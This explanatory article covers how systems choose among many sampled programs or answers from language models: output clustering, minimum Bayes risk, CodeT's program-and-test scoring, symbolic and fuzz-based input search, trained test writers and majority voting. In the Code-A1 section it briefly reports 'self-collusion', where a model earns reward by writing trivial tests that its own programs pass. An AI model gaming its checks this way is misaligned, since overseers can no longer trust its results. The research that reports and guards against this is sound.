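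o1-ioi also used the contest's feedback to filter programs without a judge. Solving a subtask revealed the correct outputs for its test inputs. For any harder subtask that included the solved one, o1-ioi then discarded programs whose outputs on those inputs differed.

OpenAI measured some of these parts on simulated Codeforces contests, where a higher rating means better results against other competitors:

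| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| with a filter using the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |

The public-test filter accounts for 285 of the 407 points gained. The other 122 come from everything else in the strategy, including the clusters and the learned score, and OpenAI doesn't break them down further.

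At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average, and allowing 10,000 submissions per problem would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The selector therefore gained 57 points over random choice, a little over a quarter of the roughly 206 points that 10,000 submissions would have gained.

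OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same six problems with a far simpler selection rule that used no clusters or learned score. They sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 for which the model had used the most computation while reasoning. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. An early version of o3 also reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 in the simulated contests.

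OpenAI concludes that o3's training made the hand-built selection strategy unnecessary. The comparison only partly supports this, because o3 was also a much better programmer and OpenAI gives no score for o3 with clustering. The way o3 worked provides some further evidence, since it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs before answering. This is differential testing within a single candidate, and it kept out of the pool of candidates many mistakes that a selector might otherwise have caught.

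### When correct programs are rare

The rule that worked for o3 failed with another model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested several selectors on the 2025 olympiad. The system, GenCluster, sampled 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It grouped the programs using 100 generated inputs per subtask, again with a 75% rule for validators, and deleted any cluster that produced an empty output on any input.

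| How GenCluster chose up to 50 submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| programs with the longest reasoning, without clusters | 277.36 |
| largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| random programs | 300.10 |
| clusters with the most widely shared outputs | 314.22 |
| winners of a tournament judged by a model | 446.75 |
| no limit on submissions | 499.51 |

Ranking by size did no better than random choice. The method in the fourth row also counts partial agreement. For each test input, the selector counts how many programs gave each output, and a cluster gets credit for every output it shares with other clusters, even if none of them matches its whole signature. This added about 14 points, but the gain could easily be chance, since the scores with 5,000 programs seem to come from single runs.

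Samadi and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the problems. If only ten of 5,000 programs are correct, they form a cluster of at most ten. Any cluster of more than ten programs that share a mistake will rank above it, and a hard problem can have dozens of these. GenCluster typically found several hundred clusters per subtask, averaging roughly ten programs each. The 50 submissions had to cover all of a problem's subtasks, so no program from a correct cluster ranked sixtieth would be submitted.

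Using more test inputs also solved only part of the problem. When Samadi and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 5 to 100, correct and incorrect programs shared a cluster less often. But the clusters also became smaller and more numerous, which made the right one harder to find with a limited number of submissions.

The tournament solved much of this problem by using gpt-oss-120b as a judge. GenCluster took the program with the longest reasoning from each cluster, had the judge compare it with programs from ten randomly chosen clusters, and ranked the clusters by wins. The resulting score was above the gold threshold of 438.3. When a random program represented each cluster instead, the score was 406.49, so long reasoning was a useful signal within a cluster even though it was a poor one across the whole pool. The judge was still far too unreliable to choose a single submission.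 The best available program was in the top-ranked cluster on 17 of the 39 subtasks and in the top 50 clusters on 35.

### Minimum Bayes risk

Choosing the largest cluster is a special case of *minimum Bayes risk*, an older rule from statistics. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that the rule picks the output with the lowest expected error instead of the one with the highest probability. The right answer is unknown, so the selector compares each candidate with the others instead and picks the one that differs least from the rest.

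Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, applied this to programs by comparing what they output. For a set P of candidates, their selector returns the program p that minimises

L(p) = Σ_q ℓ(p, q), summed over all q in P

where ℓ(p, q) is 0 if p and q give the same output on every test input and 1 if they differ on any of them. If a program belongs to a cluster of size m among N candidates, it differs from the other N − m, so L(p) = N − m. In the first example, the loss is 4 for each correct program, 5 for E, F and G, and 7 for H. The lowest loss always belongs to the largest cluster.

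A program that fails to run on an input counts as different from all others, including those that failed in the same way, so crashing programs can't be selected just because there are many of them. Shi and colleagues break ties by choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Other loss functions give different results. Suppose ℓ is the fraction of test inputs on which two programs differ. Program A differs from each of E, F and G on one input out of two and from H on both, for a total loss of 2.5. Program E differs from each of the four correct programs on one input and from H on one, also for a total of 2.5. The two clusters are now tied because H agrees with the wrong cluster about [−3, −1]. Counting partial agreement uses more evidence, but it also means that one wrong program can lower another's loss.

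Shi and colleagues tested their rule with Codex on Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. On average, 48.5% of single queries were correct, and selecting from 25 raised this to 63.6%. Some of that improvement comes from avoiding queries that don't run, since the other selection methods improved considerably when they also discarded programs that failed to run.

The best results came at temperatures below 0.5, and accuracy dropped quickly as the temperature approached 1. This conflicts with the usual advice to raise the temperature when drawing many samples. Selection by agreement works only when correct programs outnumber those that share any one mistake, so unusual candidates help it less.

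### Better inputs or a better rule

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) examines which part of the procedure matters most. It compares selectors in 18 configurations, using three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with 50 candidates per problem. One selector chose the largest cluster, another used minimum Bayes risk with credit for partial agreement, and a third weighted each program by how often it ran without an error. The differences between the first selector and the other two were never statistically significant.

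The source of the test inputs made a much larger difference. The best method had a model first list ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then write five concrete inputs of each kind. These are the results for the largest-cluster selector on HumanEval+, with 100 candidates:

| Source of test inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
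|---|---|---|---|
| kinds of input first, then values | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| values written directly by the model | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| random values | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| only the examples in the task | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

With any one source of inputs, the three rules stayed within 1.4 points of each other. A small number of inputs was enough. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten and 97.0% with thirty, and adding more didn't raise it further. This fits the example of the eight programs, where one well-chosen list of negative numbers was more useful than any number of lists containing a positive number.

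Jiang and colleagues also report that the best execution-based selector beat a majority vote over output patterns by 19 to 52 points. The gap is large mainly because the majority vote did badly. It discarded every program that raised an error on even one generated input, and some of those inputs were outside the task's intended range. It scored between 39% and 77%, far below the score from taking the first program with valid syntax.

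The gains almost disappear when the baseline is simply the first valid program. On MBPP+, that program was correct 93.7% of the time on average over the nine configurations, while the largest-cluster selector scored 93.4%. On HumanEval+, the selector was ahead by only 0.6 points on average, ranging from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better. The HumanEval+ baseline came from a single run per model.

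The selector had little room to improve on these tasks. On average, the programs for a problem fell into 1.2 to 1.5 clusters, and the largest contained 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates. Most of the remaining failures were on problems where no candidate was correct. The selector made 119 errors when a correct program was available, all on 52 problems. In these cases, the correct behaviour was not the most common one. In 88 of these 119 cases, a single program that the model wrote at temperature 0 was correct.

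The finding that inputs matter more than the rule holds for easy tasks on which most candidates agree. At the olympiad, changing how GenCluster ranked the clusters raised its score by almost 150 points. But the better ranking rule used new evidence from a judge, whereas the three rules Jiang and colleagues compared all used the same outputs.

Grouping also took relatively little time. Running 50 programs on 50 inputs took 10 to 30 seconds per problem, while the model took 90 to 700 seconds.

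### Searching for an input that separates two programs

A tool can search for inputs that distinguish programs by analysing the programs themselves. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. At each branch, the tool records the condition for taking each direction. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the conditions along some path and make two programs behave differently. For programs A and E in the earlier example, the solver could use the path on which every number is negative and return a list such as [−1].

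Their selector first removes programs that fail the public examples. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing cluster, beginning with the largest. If the solver finds an input on which the two programs' outputs differ, the selector moves on to the next cluster. If the solver finds no such input within a time limit, the program joins the cluster, though the two programs may still differ on a path the solver didn't check. A program that matches no existing cluster starts a new one.

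One contest problem was to find the largest product of a non-empty group of numbers from a list. All ten candidates passed the public tests. The solver then found an input, [0, 0, −1], for which one candidate returned 0 and another returned 1. In the final clustering, seven programs, all correct, formed one cluster, and the other three were on their own.

With ten candidates per problem, this selector raised average accuracy across seven models from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest-style problems. On both benchmarks it closed about 60% of the gap between a random candidate's accuracy and coverage. Asking the model that wrote the programs to pick the best one raised the averages only to 76.1% and 56.9%.

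Part of the improvement came from filtering programs with the public examples. Without that filter, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, about half of the gain or more. The largest cluster consisted mostly of wrong programs in 64 cases on HumanEval+, up from 35, and in 151 on LiveCodeBench, up from 78. Even a few expected outputs can therefore help correct some of the shared mistakes that can't be found by comparing programs with each other.

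Cho and colleagues also tested whether restricting the search to valid inputs helps. This raised the tool's accuracy at deciding whether two programs were equivalent from 72.1% to 86.6% on LiveCodeBench, but the accuracy of the submitted programs barely changed, from 64.6% to 64.7%. The result supports the observation from AlphaCode that invalid inputs are often good enough for choosing a program.

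DiffCodeGen, a system by He and colleagues, finds inputs by fuzzing, which means running a program on a stream of altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of its code. It fuzzes one of the candidates for a minute, then runs all of them on the inputs it has collected. The distance between two programs is the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ. DiffCodeGen divides the programs into two clusters by distance and submits the most central program of the larger one. Programs in the same cluster don't have to agree on every input, so one unusual output doesn't put a program in a cluster of its own.

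Fuzzing just one program is risky because, if that program has no code for some special case, the fuzzer is less likely to keep an input that would reveal the omission. He and colleagues, however, expect the choice of program to fuzz to make little difference, because all the candidates implement the same description.

With 18 candidates and no example tests, DiffCodeGen improved on a single candidate by 0.5 to 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench, depending on the model and how the candidates were varied. GPT-4o mini gained the most, rising from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, rose from 88.5% to 91.2%. The exact form of clustering again mattered little. For GPT-4.1 nano, choosing the most central program without dividing the candidates gave 53.4%, compared with 54.4% for two clusters.

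He and colleagues then gave the same execution results to judges. On programs by GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, two methods that used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge and one that used a reward model came within about two points of clustering. The only clear improvement was on programs by GPT-4.1 nano, where a judge that scored each program separately reached 50.9%, against 46.4% for clustering. That judge was a stronger model than the one that wrote the programs, so some of its advantage may have come from being able to solve more of the problems itself. Scoring the programs this way used about 14 million tokens per evaluation, while clustering used none.

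The largest cluster can still be wrong if most programs make the same mistake or if the task description is ambiguous. Suppose a task asks for the largest sum of any part of a list but doesn't say whether that part may be empty. For a list of negative numbers, returning 0 and returning the largest number are both reasonable. The sizes of the two clusters then show only which reading the model produces more often. A system that submits a program from the larger cluster picks one reading without telling the user that the task is ambiguous, even though it has already found an input on which the two readings give different outputs.

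## Letting the model write the tests too

Comparing two programs' outputs for the list [−3, −1] can show that they differ, but not which is correct. The selector needs the expected output to decide that. If nobody has supplied it, a developer can ask the model to write test cases and predict their outputs.

But the predicted outputs are often wrong. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency Meets Verification* that only 35 to 51% of the tests a Gemma model wrote for BigCodeBench, a set of realistic Python tasks, were valid. If half of the tests are wrong, a correct program has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten chosen at random, so the strict filter used with human-written examples would discard nearly every correct program. The selector instead has to assess the reliability of the programs and the tests at the same time.

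### How CodeT scores programs and tests

The best-known method is CodeT, from Microsoft. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, describe a procedure that they call dual execution agreement:

1. Sample programs from the task description. For HumanEval they drew 100 per problem, after removing the worked examples from the description.
2. Ask the same model for test cases. The prompt gives the function with an empty body, a comment asking for a check of its correctness, and the word "assert", which begins a Python test. They drew 100 samples and kept up to five tests from each.
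3. Run every program on every test.
4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Score each group and submit a program from the highest-scoring one.

If S_x is the set of programs in a group and S_y is the set of tests they pass, the score is

f(S) = |S_x| · |S_y|

They used √|S_x| · |S_y| instead in the experiments because they considered passing more tests better evidence than having more programs that agree. The square root can change which group ranks first. For a task to remove the vowels from a text, 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, while 41 programs that did not handle capital letters passed 147. The plain product gives the incorrect group the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the square root, the correct group scores higher, about 947 to 941.

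The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently and at random for a given problem. It also assumes that wrong programs vary so much that two of them will rarely pass the same tests by chance.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Choosing the largest cluster by outputs alone gave 55.1%, partly because programs that always return 0 or nothing formed large clusters. Such programs rarely pass a generated test. Coverage with the same 100 programs was 92.1%, 26 points above CodeT's accuracy.

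Generated tests were much less useful on hard problems. In another experiment, the prompt included one worked example, which could also serve as a filter:

| Share solved with one submission | No selection | CodeT | Filter on the example | Filter, then CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3% | 47.3% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| APPS, interview | 6.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| APPS, competition | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
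| CodeContests (contest problems) | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

On the contest problems, the filter solved three times as many problems as CodeT, and adding CodeT to it made the result slightly worse. Chen and colleagues blame the poor quality of the generated tests.

### One wrong answer can change the winner

The eight programs for the largest-sum task show how this happens. As before, A to D are correct, E to G return 0 when every number is negative, and H adds up all the positive numbers. Suppose that the model writes four tests and gets the last one wrong:

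| Generated test | A–D | E–G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, −1, 3] → 4 | pass | pass | fail |
| [−3, −1] → −1 | pass | fail | fail |
| [−5] → −5 | pass | fail | fail |
| [−2, −4] → 0 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass |
| Programs × tests passed | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The correct group wins easily despite the bad test. Now suppose that the model makes the same mistake about [−5]:

| Generated test | A–D | E–G | H |
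|---|---|---|---|
| [2, −1, 3] → 4 | pass | pass | fail |
| [−3, −1] → −1 | pass | fail | fail |
| [−5] → 0 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass |
| [−2, −4] → 0 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass |
| Programs × tests passed | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The wrong group now wins, and it also wins with the square root, by 5.2 to 4. Correct programs are still the most common kind, so choosing the largest cluster would have worked. The generated tests made the selection worse because they contain the same misreading as programs E to G, which violates the assumption that the model draws tests and programs independently.

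CodeT failed in this way on a very similar problem, which asked for the smallest sum of a contiguous part of a list. Sixteen wrong programs that passed 102 tests ranked above seven correct ones that passed 96. The wrong program shown in the paper starts a new sum whenever the running total is negative, which is the right step for finding the *largest* sum. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, the weaker model code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program, but CodeT did not rank it in the top group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the description.

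A test with a wrong expected output is mostly harmless if none of the programs produces that output, since every program fails the test and the ranking stays the same. The dangerous tests, which the CodeT paper calls toxic, are those that a correct solution fails but some candidate passes.

### Counting passed tests

A simpler rule is to submit the program that passes the most generated tests, without considering how many other programs agree with it. On HumanEval, this worked only for the strongest of the three Codex models:

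| Model | One program | Most tests passed | Most programs in the group | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 29.9% | 41.2% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 44.4% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 65.8% |

One task was to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six programs only checked whether there was a withdrawal, but they passed 255 tests, while the 79 correct programs passed 248. Selecting by the number of tests passed would therefore choose one of the six wrong programs. CodeT chooses a correct one because it also takes into account how many programs agree.

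Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, work out when counting tests is reliable. Let α be the chance that a generated test contradicts a correct solution. For a given wrong program, let δ be the chance that a test accepts the correct solution and rejects that program. With N candidates, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests on valid inputs,

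P(the selector picks a wrong program) ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

where δ is the value for the wrong program that is hardest to catch, and must be larger than α. In the first table above, α is 1/4 and δ for programs E to G is 2/4. In the second they are 2/4 and 1/4, so drawing more tests from the same mixture would make the wrong choice more certain.

The bound is also loose. With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.3 between δ and α, it takes 127 tests to guarantee an error rate below 5%. Xu and colleagues used only 16 or 32 tests per problem in their main experiments, so the case for their method depends on the measured results.

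### Training models to write better tests

The formula gives a test writer two goals, to write fewer wrong tests and to catch more wrong programs. Xu and colleagues trained for these goals in turn, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), trains one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if a known correct solution passes it. In the second, the test must also fail a particular wrong program taken from the model's own recent attempts. Training on the second goal from the start gave almost no rewards for many steps, because a weak model rarely wrote a test that met both conditions.

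They trained on 6,318 problems. For selection, the model then wrote one test for each candidate, and the selector pooled the tests and counted passes. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, with 32 candidates per problem:

| Model | One program | Its own tests | Public and own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 28.6% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| after TCS | 37.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

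Before training, the public tests alone gave 46.0%, so the model's own tests added almost nothing to them.

An experiment with a smaller model helps separate the effect of better tests from that of better programs. On TACO, another set of programming problems, training only on programs raised single-program accuracy from 5.6% to 11.2%, but selecting programs with the model's own tests added only 0.8 points. Training only on tests raised single-program accuracy to 7.9%, and selection added 7.5 points. Training on both raised it to 12.3%, and selection added 8.2 points.

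Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue against using one model to write both programs and tests. A model that sees its own programs while writing tests can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests that the programs pass, which they call self-collusion. Code-A1 instead trains two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for writing valid tests that the first one's programs fail. It checks each test against a known correct solution and replaces wrong expected outputs. It also keeps tests that earlier programs failed in a store called the Mistake Book, so that old bugs don't return unnoticed.

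The trained 3-billion-parameter code model averaged 66.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 65.1% after training on human-written tests. The accuracy of the test model's tests, measured with five tests per task, rose from 20.9% to 30.9%, so most were still wrong.

The effect on selection was smaller. Using the untrained test model to choose among the trained code model's programs raised the average from 66.2% to 67.5%, and the trained test model raised it to 67.8%. Code-A1's benefit therefore came mostly from better programs, whereas TCS improved selection substantially.

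Both methods need a correct solution for every training problem. They can choose among programs for a new task without one, but then nothing corrects a test that repeats the model's misreading of the task.

### The Verification Trap

Tests and programs can also share a mistake that a person put in the prompt. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to the HumanEval+ and MBPP tasks that falsely guaranteed that the input was already sorted. The grading tests stayed the same and still included unsorted inputs. For comparison, they also tried adding a harmless sentence.

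An unsorted list is what exposes a program that relies on the false guarantee. This is the share of generated tests with list inputs that used one on HumanEval+:

| Model writing the tests | Original prompt | Harmless sentence | False guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6% | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42.8% | 42.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 40.6% | 41.8% | 21.8% |

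The largest model lost nearly half of these tests. He and colleagues describe this as a blind spot, but their test-writing prompt also told the model to stay within the input limits stated in the task, which could explain why it avoided unsorted lists. Either way, the tests will not reveal the mistake to a user who has written a wrong requirement.

They then drew 64 programs per task and submitted the one that passed the largest share of the generated tests. For the 32B model, the false guarantee lowered the accuracy of the submitted programs from 85.8% to 72.0%. About half of this loss occurred because fewer tasks had a correct program available, as coverage fell by 6.5 points, from 90.5% to 84.0%. The rest occurred because the selector failed to pick an available correct program on 12.0% of tasks, up from 4.7%.

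The same pattern appeared in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, including LiveCodeBench, where the false sentence described inputs as small. The accuracy of submitted programs fell by 8.4 points on average, and selection errors accounted for 4.3 of those points.

Writing more tests helped little. Going from 5 to 30 tests per task left the 7B model's selection errors unchanged on HumanEval+ and reduced them by 2.6 points on MBPP. Deleting the false sentence from the test writer's prompt worked better. With the same pool of programs from the 7B model, this cut selection errors by 2.9 points when the 7B model wrote the tests, 7.9 points when the 32B model did and 4.3 points when GPT-4o mini did. The GPT-4o mini result suggests that switching to another company's model is not enough if its prompt contains the same false sentence.

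Two other remedies raised the 7B model's accuracy on HumanEval+ from 77.0% to 81.1% and 81.8%. Both added newly written programs to the pool for tasks that looked risky. One then gave preference to a new program if its test score was close to the best, and the other used a model judge to assess each program's robustness. But the prompt for the new programs left out the false sentence and warned against assuming sorted inputs. The experimenters could write that prompt because they knew the requirement was false, but a user who believes it wouldn't know to write such a prompt.

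### Making the tests more independent

A simple precaution is to have the model write the tests before it sees any candidate program. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that still passed at least half of the reference tests, then asked five models to write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model had first produced the faulty program in the same conversation.

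The tests written after seeing the code ran almost as many of the program's lines, and in many cases triggered the fault just as often. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the expected outputs were worse. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap.

This seems to conflict with Code-A1, where hiding the programs from the test writer during training lowered a small code model's HumanEval+ score from 72.7% to 68.7%. The training probably explains the difference. Code-A1 rewards its test writer for making the program fail, and a correct solution checks the expected outputs. An ordinary model has had no such training and may treat the program as a guide to the right answer. Hiding the programs, as CodeT already does, can't prevent the programs and tests from repeating the same misreading of the description.

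Using a different model to write the tests can help or hurt, depending on how good its tests are. In the CodeT experiments, tests from code-davinci-002 raised CodeGen's HumanEval accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7%, but code-davinci-002 was also the stronger model. Xu and colleagues instead used CodeRM-8B, a specialised test writer built on a weaker model. On LiveCodeBench, its tests selected a correct program 41.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the TCS model's own tests.

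Expected outputs can also come from running a program rather than from a model's prediction. For many problems, a slow program that tries every possibility is much easier to write than a fast one. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives the example of a programming contest problem about rearranging two rows of cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to solve it directly, but wrote a brute-force program whose outputs were all correct on inputs of size ten or less. The problem allows rows of up to 200,000 cards, so the brute-force program can check a candidate's answers on small inputs but not its speed on large ones.

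The reference program can be wrong too, and it may return an output for an input the task forbids. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) therefore adds a second check that keeps a test only if several previously accepted programs all give the reference program's output. Agreement doesn't prove the output is right, because accepted programs can share a defect. For the largest-sum task, a brute-force program that adds up every non-empty part of [−5] returns −5, which shows that programs E to G are wrong. If it also counts the empty part, it returns 0, the same wrong answer as theirs.

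## Majority vote over final answers

A slow reference program can show which output is right, but only for tasks that a program can solve. The answer to many questions is a number, a name or an option letter, so the selector has no code to run, but it can still take a majority vote over the final answers. Choosing the largest behavioural cluster is the same kind of vote, taken over output signatures instead of answers.

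### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known form of this vote:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which produces a *chain of thought*. For arithmetic, the prompt contained eight worked examples written by hand.
2. Sample m chains independently at a temperature above zero.
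3. Extract the final answer from each chain. For arithmetic, this was the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

If a_i is the answer from chain i, the method returns

â = arg max_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a), summed over i = 1, …, m

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The count ignores the reasoning, so a chain that reaches the right number through a mistake has the same vote as a sound one.

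One example from Wang and colleagues concerns a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. At temperature 0, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern to be common, with correct chains reaching the same answer through different steps and faulty chains reaching different answers.

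The software that compares the answers should treat "25", "25 miles" and "25.0" as the same, and it needs a rule for chains that never reach an answer. Mistakes at this step split the vote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options per question, until the analysis excluded responses that matched none of the options.

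In the first results, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with one chain at temperature 0 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled chains. A Codex model rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, while a much smaller model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. For LaMDA-137B, sampling different chains of reasoning helped more than reordering the prompt's examples. A vote over 40 sampled chains raised its accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%, while a vote over 40 different orderings raised it only to 19.2%. Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten chains, which usually achieve most of the gain.

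### The jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. An odd number K of jurors choose between two verdicts, and each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P(K) = Σ_k C(K, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(K−k), summed over k from (K + 1)/2 to K

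As the jury grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

With p = 0.6 and three jurors, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. Larger juries continue in the same direction, and p = 0.4 gives the mirror image:

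| Jurors | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. As with behavioural clusters, it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proves that when this condition holds, the vote almost always returns the correct answer, given enough samples.

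Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and a vote over enough samples will almost always select the correct answer. If one wrong answer gets 40%, the vote will almost always select that answer instead.

A small vote can hide this difference. With three votes and random tie-breaking, the success rate is 34% in the first case and 31% in the second, both slightly better than a single sample. With 40 votes, it is roughly 90% in the first case and 20% in the second.

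### When more votes lower the score

A benchmark mixes questions on which voting helps with questions on which it hurts, so its score can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Take a set of questions with two possible answers. On 60% of the questions, the model is right with probability 0.9, and on the other 40% it is right with probability 0.45:

| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
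|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 42.5% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 40.7% | 75.8% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | about 16% | about 66% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

As more answers are sampled, majority-vote accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly to its maximum. On the harder questions, the correct answer is only slightly less likely than the leading wrong answer, so accuracy falls slowly and keeps falling long after the easier questions have stopped improving.

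Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes in a set like this one. If α is the share of easier questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's chances of being right on the easier and harder ones,

K* = 2 · log[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the set in the table, the first logarithm is log(1.5 × 8) = log 12 and the second is log 2.75, which gives K* ≈ 4.9, so the best odd number of votes is five.

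The same rise and fall appeared with real questions. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims that a model must label as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence, the accuracy of the vote first rose and then fell as the number of samples from GPT-3.5 grew from 2 to 1,000. The model gave the correct label for one claim 67% of the time, so more votes made a correct result nearly certain. For another claim, it gave the correct label 34% of the time and one wrong label 56% of the time, so more votes made the error nearly certain.

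Accuracy can also fall first and then rise as votes are added. If 40% of the questions have p = 0.85 and the rest have p = 0.1, accuracy drops from 40.0% with one vote to 39.3% with three, then climbs back towards 40%. Voting on this set would therefore seem to hurt accuracy if tested only with three votes, and to make no difference if tested with a thousand.

### Stopping early

A system can stop sampling before it uses its full budget. If the budget is 40 samples and the first 21 agree, the rest can't change the result. Stopping sooner saves more samples but risks choosing an answer that would have lost the full vote. If two answers were equally likely, the first six samples would all agree only about 3% of the time, so six matching answers are already good evidence of which answer would win.

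Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal et al., 2023) stops drawing samples once the answers have converged. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that the method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

The savings are smaller on hard questions, because the answers take longer to converge. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. On a set of difficult science questions, the rule used an average of 40 samples for one small model and 46 for another. Its accuracy for both models was within 0.14 percentage points of always using 64. Stopping early saved computing time but didn't make the answers better, because the rule is designed to predict the result of the full vote, which may be wrong.

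A majority vote has fewer errors to correct when the model is strong. Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 98% with one reasoning chain, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which cost about fifteen times as much as one. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, twenty chains added only 0.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

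Loo calls this wasteful, and for most uses it probably is. But going from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of the remaining errors, which could justify the extra computation if errors have serious consequences. The evidence is thin, because that improvement amounts to eight problems at most. Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 chains, but a second model chose the final answer in this study. The decline may come from that model having to read so many chains, so it is weak evidence about counting votes.

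### One juror, asked many times

The jury theorem assumes that every juror is right with the same probability in every case and that jurors make mistakes independently. Samples from one model are independent on any single question, but their mistakes are correlated across a set of questions because the model is much more likely to get some questions wrong than others.

In the mixed set above, a single sample is wrong 28% of the time, but if the first sample is wrong, the second is wrong 45% of the time.

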